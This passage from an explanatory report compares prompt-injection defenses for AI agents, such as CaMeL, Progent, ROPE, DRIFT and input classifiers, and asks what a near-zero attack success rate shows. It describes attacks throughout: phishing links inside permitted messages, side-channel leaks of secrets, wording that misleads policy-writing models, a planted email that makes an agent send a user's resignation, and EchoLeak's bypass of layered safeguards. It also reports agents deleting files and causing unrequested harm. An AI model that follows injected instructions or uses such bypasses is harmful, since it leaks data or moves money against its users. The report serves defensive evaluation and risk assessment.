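The last assumption fails if some actions bypass the check. Progent can run as a proxy, which protects an existing agent without changing its code. But Shi and colleagues note that a proxy can't check tools built into the agent.

### Harm that the checks allow

Even if every assumption holds, an attacker can do harm through actions the policy allows. Ma and colleagues classified all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE across two benchmarks. In 23 of them, the agent made no harmful tool call and only recommended the attacker's hotel to the user. In 21, most of the harm came from the content of a permitted message. For example, a user asked the agent to send Alice an article summary, and the agent also sent her a phishing link. In the other 7, the user had left a sensitive choice entirely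 to text that an attacker could write.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, found the same gap in a monitor that restricts which files an agent may delete. In 42 trials, a component with a valid permit requested deletions within the permitted area, and the agent carried them out in 31. The monitor could verify that the permit was genuine and covered those files, but not whether anyone wanted them deleted.

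Agents can also leak secrets without sending them directly. CaMeL's developers analyzed several such side channels, including one in which the agent makes a web request only if a secret has a certain value. An attacker who sees whether the request arrives learns something about the secret. According to *PolicySniff*, CaMeL has a strict mode for the side channels in this analysis that depend on conditions and errors.

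*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks in the way CaMeL tracks information. The first occurs when a program skips a step. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If a high bank balance causes the program to skip that step, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The second leak occurs because CaMeL retries a program after an error. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough retries can reveal the whole secret.

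These leaks are hard to exploit and matter less for payments than for confidential data. Harm from permitted actions is a bigger problem for most agents, because their users want them to send messages and pay bills.

### How the checks fare against adaptive attackers

There have been few adaptive tests of these systems so far, though AutoDojo's attacks had little success against defenses that constrain the agent's actions. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with the same small model acting as the agent and writing the policies. They wrote one attack by hand to persuade the policy-writing model to allow a malicious action. The attack described the action as a necessary step that the user had already authorized. The table gives average attack success rates over three runs.

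| Setting | No defense | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the static one on average, probably because the gentler wording that suited the policy writer was also less likely to influence the agent. Narisetty and colleagues suggest this explanation and say that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. The workspace agent ignored the injections even without Progent, so including it only lowers the averages. Excluding the workspace agent, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

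Shi and colleagues also tested Progent against adaptive attacks, using two handwritten attacks on the policy updates and one automated search. The attack success rate rose only slightly, even though they automatically approved every proposed policy expansion to imitate a careless user. Neither team tried an attack that used only actions Progent already allowed, which would be the natural way around it.

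Some designs did worse when Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo's attacker on AgentDyn, the benchmark with more complex tasks. Attacks succeeded against Progent more than 12% of the time on two of three models. DRIFT predicts the agent's tool calls from the request and has a language model judge any departures. On Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate against it rose from 7.1% with static attacks to 28.5% with adaptive ones. The rate against ROPE barely changed on any model. The ROPE team was testing its own defense against competitors, but the pattern is plausible because DRIFT's judge reads text that the attacker wrote, so better wording can mislead it, whereas ROPE's final check only compares values.

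### An output filter with no leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) is sometimes taken as broader evidence for checks in code. The researchers, mostly from the security-testing company Swept AI, put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt. An automated attacker then tried to extract the secrets through chat, making ten attempts in each of up to 500 rounds and rewriting the ones that came closest. The researchers compared nine configurations, including one with no defense.

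An input filter that combined a list of known attack patterns with a Gemini 2.5 Pro classifier had a severe leak by round 39. The best defense that relied on instructions to the model lasted until round 277. Only the two configurations with an output filter never leaked. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

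The result covers only leaks of exact text. A reply counted as a leak only if it contained a secret, the bot's name, or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter blocks replies that contain such text, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. If the bot had spelled out a password one letter at a time, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both rely on exact matches.

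The filter also needs a list of what to block. A developer knows the secrets in a system prompt but has no similar list of every account an agent shouldn't pay. The study didn't test indirect injection either, because its attackers were users typing to a chatbot. A model can't reveal a password it never receives, so the study's advice to keep secrets out of prompts probably applies better to agents than the filter does.

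### Legitimate requests that the checks block

The main practical objection to these defenses is that users often want an agent to act on what it reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to follow the instructions John just emailed about updating a code repository. Nobody can write the full plan before reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning separate from untrusted data.

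AgentDojo mostly fails to capture this drawback. Only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures that Narisetty and colleagues quote. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning, and each includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack and the success rate of static attacks.

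| Defense | GPT-4o: tasks completed | Attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% | 58.3% | 14.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

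CaMeL completed no tasks because it fixed its program before the agent read anything. Progent did badly because its policy writer had trouble choosing permissions among more than 30 tools, and the mistakes built up over long tasks. But two of the three classifiers also made the agent nearly useless, and the third stopped few attacks, so the loss of utility on these tasks is a poor reason to prefer classifiers to action constraints.

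The test also put systems that ask the user for help at a disadvantage. CaMeL and Progent are meant to ask the user to confirm actions they can't approve on their own, but Li and colleagues told the agents to complete every task without asking for confirmation. An agent that asks before it pays an unfamiliar account is still useful, even if it may be slower.

ROPE recovers some of the lost task completion. With GPT-4o mini, it completed 36.7% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, and static attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. Three of ROPE's authors also worked on AgentDyn, so repeating the test on tasks designed by others would be useful.

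Stricter policies can reduce utility on simpler tasks too. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Some evaluations leave the checks off, including the one by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who wanted to study control flow alone. Utility measured without the checks doesn't describe a system that would stop the forged bill.

### What a low attack success rate tests here

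The argument for a classifier is largely statistical. It stopped most attacks in a test, so people expect it to stop most later. A defense that constrains the agent's actions is instead justified by its design. If the policy, the labels and the coverage are right, the agent can't take a forbidden action, however persuasive the injected text is. Measuring the attack success rate then tests whether the code implements the design and whether those assumptions hold.

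Leong's monitor was tested in this way. No file outside the permitted area was deleted in any of the 1,350 trials, although 750 ended before the model ran because the monitor had rejected a forged or altered record. The agent tried to delete something outside the area 83 times, including 34 attempts through a symbolic link, a shortcut that would have fooled a simple check of the file's path. Leong calls this a test of correctness and says it doesn't estimate robustness against adaptive attackers.

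A static attack success rate is more informative for such a defense in one respect. ROPE's decision on a payment to a given account does not depend on how the attacker words the request, so a crude attack that gets the agent to attempt the payment tests the check as well as a subtle one would. But an attack tests the check only if the agent attempts the payment, so a count of forbidden calls that the agent attempted and the system blocked would be more informative than the success rate alone.

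The advantage doesn't extend to a model that writes the policy or judges the agent's actions after reading untrusted text. The attacker's wording then matters again, as it did for DRIFT. A fixed set of attacks covers only the goals its designers thought of, so it may miss harm that the permitted actions allow. Even a security proof doesn't guarantee a perfect score. Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter with machine-checked security theorems, and attacks still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

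A system can also have a very low attack success rate when its security guarantee is broken. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems of several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. But they had already used a planted database entry to show that untrusted text could take control of an agent protected by CaMeL, and an attacker who knew about the gap between agents could have targeted it every time.

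## When a near-zero rate should count in favour of deployment

A company that puts a classifier in front of an agent might claim that the classifier reduces the number of successful attacks. It might also claim that its controls limit the damage from any successful attack to a known amount. A near-zero attack success rate can support the first claim but not the second, because it measures how often attacks succeed and not how much damage they do.

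### The evidence each claim needs

To show that a classifier reduces incidents, a tester has to compare the attack success rate with and without it, using attacks like those the agent will face in use. Even a classifier that stops only half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed may well be worth paying for, because it halves the number of incidents.

Testing a bound on damage starts by assuming that an attack has worked. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, uses two terms for this. An agent's effective blast radius is the harm it could still do with all the security controls working. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If a bank's software refuses any payment above $500 to an unfamiliar account, a single payment to such an account can lose at most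 $500, whatever the agent has read. The evidence for this bound is the rule and tests of whether it can be bypassed, for example by splitting a large payment into small ones.

A bound covers only the actions the control governs. OpenAI describes a support agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies for a person to approve before they are sent. The approval step limits what the agent can send in those replies, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them another way.

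OpenAI also distinguishes enforced policies from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews the agent's work. It advises companies never to rely on an advisory check alone to prevent an action that must not happen automatically. An input classifier can block text, but it seems closer to an advisory check because its output is only an estimate.

### Whether 99% is a failing grade

In *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, Willison (2023) called 99% filtering a failing grade in security, because motivated attackers will keep trying until they find the remaining 1%. He argued that nobody's data would be safe if the standard defense against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he later gave the same grade to commercial products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

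Willison is right that a classifier doesn't bound the damage, since no detection rate limits what the missed attacks can do. But his slogan is too strong as a verdict on whether a classifier is worth having, and his own position has always been milder. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) allowed that 95% might be good enough for some applications. He added that in others the threat hardly matters, as when a malicious user only gets a strange answer in private.

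The comparison with SQL injection also sets a standard that no filter for ordinary language can meet. Willison accepts that developers will therefore sometimes have to refuse to build what people ask for. In 2023 he proposed giving tools only to a model that never sees untrusted text, much as CaMeL later did. But he called this a terrible solution because it was fiddly to build and ruled out many useful features.

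Britain's NCSC holds a similar view of the risk but is more accepting of partial measures. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, says there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact. It adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. It also recommends avoiding products that claim to stop prompt injection and looking for makers who understand how theirs reduces it.

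David C also passes on a simple rule: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. The worry behind this advice comes from the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites without protection. It took a decade of breaches to change their habits.

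### The case for layers and constant updates

OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compares it to online scams. It still thinks layered defenses are worth deploying if it updates them quickly enough to make attacks difficult. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for weaknesses in its browser agent. A language model trained by reinforcement learning proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders, so its attacking model should learn faster than outside attackers can.

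In one case, the attacking model wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used attacks like this to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all users. The post doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) also describes prompt injection as a problem that developers can't solve permanently.

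Adding layers of defense can offset a large increase in attacks, at least under favorable assumptions. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models cyberattacks in general. If each of *n* layers independently fails with probability *p*, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability *p*^*n*. Three layers that each fail 1% of the time let through one attempt in a million. A fourth such layer reduces this to one in 100 million, which offsets a hundredfold increase in attempts.

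Attackers who learn change this a great deal. Lohn also considers an attacker who, having once found a way past a layer, can get past it every time. The average number of failed attempts before every layer falls is then

*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

For the same three layers, this is 297 failed attempts. An attacker who learns needs about 300 attempts instead of about a million, so the defender has to notice the attack while it is under way. If the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each failed attempt, the chance that all 297 go unnoticed is about one in 4 million. If the chance of detecting each one is only 0.1%, the attacker goes unnoticed 74% of the time.

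Lohn's example has 15 layers, which is more than most agents have. The layers also have to fail for different reasons. If three language models judge the same email, one convincing forgery may fool them all. A classifier, a payment limit and a delay on payments to new accounts are much less likely to fail together. OpenAI similarly compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software limits how much the worker can refund.

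Anthropic has gone further than most in relying on layered classifiers. In its coding agent, Claude Code, auto mode's action classifier also replaces most permission requests to the user. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports showing 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

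This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about incidents, because it compares the new control with the real alternative. However, the testers knew they were in a test environment, so people might take more care with their own files. The experiment also tested dangerous commands in general rather than injected ones.

The prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned is weaker evidence for auto mode than 0 successes in 720 attempts would suggest, because there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, or in about two of 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In the same test, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's equivalent reviewer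 cut their success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of these attacks, and Apollo tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The update therefore helped against unseen attacks too, which supports updating regularly, but a determined attacker could still find many attacks that get through.

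Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison and Anthropic agree that classifiers reduce incidents but disagree about how much more freedom agents should have as a result.

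### What a success costs

How much freedom is reasonable depends on the cost of a successful attack. The expected loss over a year is

*N* × ASR × *D*

where *N* is the number of attempts and *D* is the average damage from each success. The table is an illustration that assumes 1,000 attempts a year. The 0.2% is a typical near-zero rate, and the 28% is what AutoDojo's adaptive attacks achieved against PIGuard with GPT-4o mini.

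| ASR | Successes a year | Loss at $50 each | Loss at $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | $100 | $400,000 |
| 28% | 280 | $14,000 | $56 million |

An agent whose failures are minor can do less harm overall at a 28% attack success rate than an agent whose failures are serious does at 0.2%. The attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show which of two agents is safer to deploy.

Losses can also vary widely from year to year. With 1,000 independent attempts a year and a 0.2% success rate, about 14% of years would have no successful attack and about 5% would have five or more, costing at least $1 million at the higher price. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a text that works will use it again. The same average loss could then come from many quiet years and one disastrous year, which a small company might not survive.

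Whether to add a classifier and whether to deploy the agent are separate decisions. Without PIGuard, the adaptive attacks in that experiment succeeded 52.4% of the time, which would mean 524 successes a year. At $200,000 each, PIGuard would save $48.8 million a year, so the company should use it. But the company would still lose $56 million a year with PIGuard, so it should not deploy the agent.

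If a successful attack would cost only $50, the company could reasonably deploy the agent without the classifier. PIGuard would save $12,200 a year by preventing attacks, but it also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed by 22.8 percentage points. If the agent handles 100,000 tasks a year and each uncompleted task wastes $1 of someone's time, the lost tasks would cost $22,800.

### Who attacks in practice

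The figure of 1,000 attempts is invented, and few companies know the real number for their own agents. Research on older kinds of computer crime suggests that the real number may be far below the number of possible attacks. Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many have obvious weaknesses. One explanation, from Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), is that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, after paying for the attempts that yield nothing. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

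*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that protecting against every possible attack makes sense for high-assurance systems but is entirely inappropriate for financially motivated crime against two billion internet users. There aren't enough attackers for everyone to face a persistent one. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attackers who put effort into each victim look for the few with a lot to steal and ignore the rest. Willison's attacker, who keeps looking for the last 1%, is a real threat to a company's payment system but probably not to most people's inboxes.

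A classifier can change these incentives. Suppose an attempt costs the attacker $1 and a success brings in $100. At an ASR of 5%, each attempt brings in $5 on average, so the attack is profitable. At 0.2%, it brings in only 20 cents, so a rational attacker gives up and *N* falls too. But if a success brings in $200,000, a 0.2% chance is worth $400 per attempt, and the attacker can afford to spend a good deal on improving the odds. A low ASR may therefore deter people who attack low-value targets in bulk but hardly discourage those who go after high-value ones.

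In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl that offers some evidence about who is planting injections now. Common Crawl is an archive of public web pages that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. Google looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the matches were harmless articles about prompt injection, the kind of text that also sets off input classifiers.

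Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents off a site. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the number could have been small both before and after the increase.

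The survey searched for known phrases, so it would miss injections written as ordinary business text, and its archive leaves out private email and most social media. The results are good evidence that crude attacks on the public web have mostly been harmless, but weak evidence about attacks on particular companies. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using agents to cut costs.

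Skilled attackers can already get past a deployed classifier. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an exploit that the security company Aim Labs reported in a Microsoft assistant. The exploit evaded Microsoft's prompt injection classifier, then overcame the remaining safeguards one after another, and could send private data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. Because the report came from security researchers, it doesn't show how often criminals attempt such attacks. It does show that several layers of defence can fail together when someone designs an attack around each of them.

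### Limiting damage with the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to limit damage that doesn't depend on an ASR. According to the rule, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta also makes Prompt Guard 2, so it evidently doesn't think its own classifier is that reliable yet.

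In Meta's example, an attacker wants to use an email assistant to steal the contents of an inbox. The developer can block the theft by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from it, or by requiring a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. Each option removes something the attacker needs. An agent can also switch between configurations during a session, for instance by researching a topic on the open web and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

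The rule aims to prevent only the worst outcomes, and Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows it can still give the user a misleading summary. Many useful agents need all three properties. An agent that pays bills, for example, reads text from outsiders, has access to a bank account and moves money, so under the rule its safety depends largely on the person who approves the payments.

Anthropic's data give some reason to doubt that a person who must approve every step will catch the dangerous ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In the experiment with paid testers, the share of dangerous commands that people refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. But users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans. Some of those rejections surely concern quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people review a few large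 decisions more carefully than many small ones. Asking for approval only before the agent pays a new account would probably protect a company better than asking at every step.

Limits on communication don't depend on anyone's attention. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts the network requests that ChatGPT can make, so an injection that fools the model has fewer ways to send data out. Willison welcomed it because no AI system decides what to let through, but he pointed out that its existence implies the default settings protect less well against determined attackers. OpenAI's security chief described it as a tool for people at elevated risk, who would accept losing some features. If Herley is right about attackers, it makes sense to aim the mode at these people, since they are the most likely to face a persistent attacker.

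### How a good score can increase the risk

A near-zero rate can make an agent more dangerous if its operator responds by giving it more power. Suppose a company faces 1,000 attempts a year and limits each payment to $500. At an ASR of 2%, it can expect 20 successful attacks, costing up to $10,000 in total. A new classifier then cuts the ASR to 0.2%, and the company raises the limit to $10,000. It can now expect only two successful attacks, but they could cost up to $20,000 in total, because the limit rose twentyfold while the ASR fell tenfold. The higher limit also makes the agent a more attractive target, and the 0.2% may hold only for static attacks.

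A long period without incidents can have the same effect as a good score. Willison relays Johann Rehberger's argument that AI companies are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security, and are dropping human oversight because nothing went wrong last time. Rehberger applies Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", which describes how organizations that get away with ignoring safety rules come to treat this as normal, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

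Auto mode is a partial example. Anthropic used test results for auto mode to justify making it the default, and promotes it as a way to leave agents running for hours. The human approvals it replaced seem to have offered little protection. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to run, so differences between the users may explain part of the gap. Even with a lower rate per session, total harm could rise if people run many more sessions or give the agent riskier work.

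OpenAI recommends that before a company extends an agent's reach, it write down credible ways the agent could fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. OpenAI calls this an expansion gate. A static attack success rate provides very little of this information.

### Questions to ask about a reported rate

Before treating a near-zero rate as a reason to deploy an agent, a company should ask:

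- Who would attack this agent, and what could they gain?
- What did the attackers in the test know about the defense, and how much time and computing power did they have?
- How often did the same attacks succeed without the defense?
- How many tries did the attackers get, and does the rate count attempts or scenarios?
- How much harmless text does the defense block, and how many tasks can the agent still complete?
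- What is the worst thing the agent can do, and can anyone undo it?
- If an attack gets through, who will notice, and how quickly can they stop it?

The answers about attackers, baseline and tries determine whether the reported rate is good evidence of fewer incidents. The answer about harmless text shows what the company gives up for that reduction. Being wrong about all of these matters little if the agent's worst possible action does little damage and can be undone. If that action is damaging and irreversible, the company is still exposed to an attack the testers didn't find, even after an excellent result from a strong adaptive test.

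Companies often have to prepare for a bypass. According to OpenAI's guide, stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. An access token issued to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and revoking a credential may not halt work already in progress. David C recommends recording the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal them.

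### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents use the same classifier and each has a static ASR of 0.2%. One summarizes a user's email and has no other tools, and the software that displays its summaries can't contact outside servers. (EchoLeak shows why this should be checked, since an assistant that seems only to read may be able to send data out.) The other reads suppliers' invoices and pays them.

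| Question | Email summarizer | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Pranksters, advertisers, bulk scammers | Thieves who have chosen this company |
| Knowledge and effort | Little effort is worthwhile | Worth studying suppliers and rehearsing |
| Undefended baseline | Shows whether the classifier earns its cost | Shows the same, but can't justify deployment |
| Tries | Many copies of a few texts | Fewer, but better prepared |
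| False alarms | The summary leaves out a message | A supplier gets paid late |
| Worst action | A misleading summary, which the user can check | A large payment that the bank may not recover |
| After a bypass | The user opens the original email | Losses continue until someone checks the accounts |

For the summarizer, the 0.2% attack success rate is a modest point in favor of deployment, and the company doesn't need to know the rate against adaptive attackers precisely. Even if 28% of attacks worked, a thousand attacks a year at $50 per success would cost $14,000. This changes if another agent acts on the summaries, because a misleading summary could then lead to a payment.

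For the payments agent, the same 0.2% counts very little in favour of deployment. A low rate against skilled attackers who knew the defense and had many tries would count for more, but the company would still need to limit its losses. Its software could hold any payment to a new or changed account until an employee has called the supplier on a number already on file, and cap the agent's total payments to such accounts at $10,000 a month. If those controls work, forged account details can cost at most $120,000 a year, whatever the attack success rate. The company can then decide whether it could afford that loss, and use the classifier to make it less likely.
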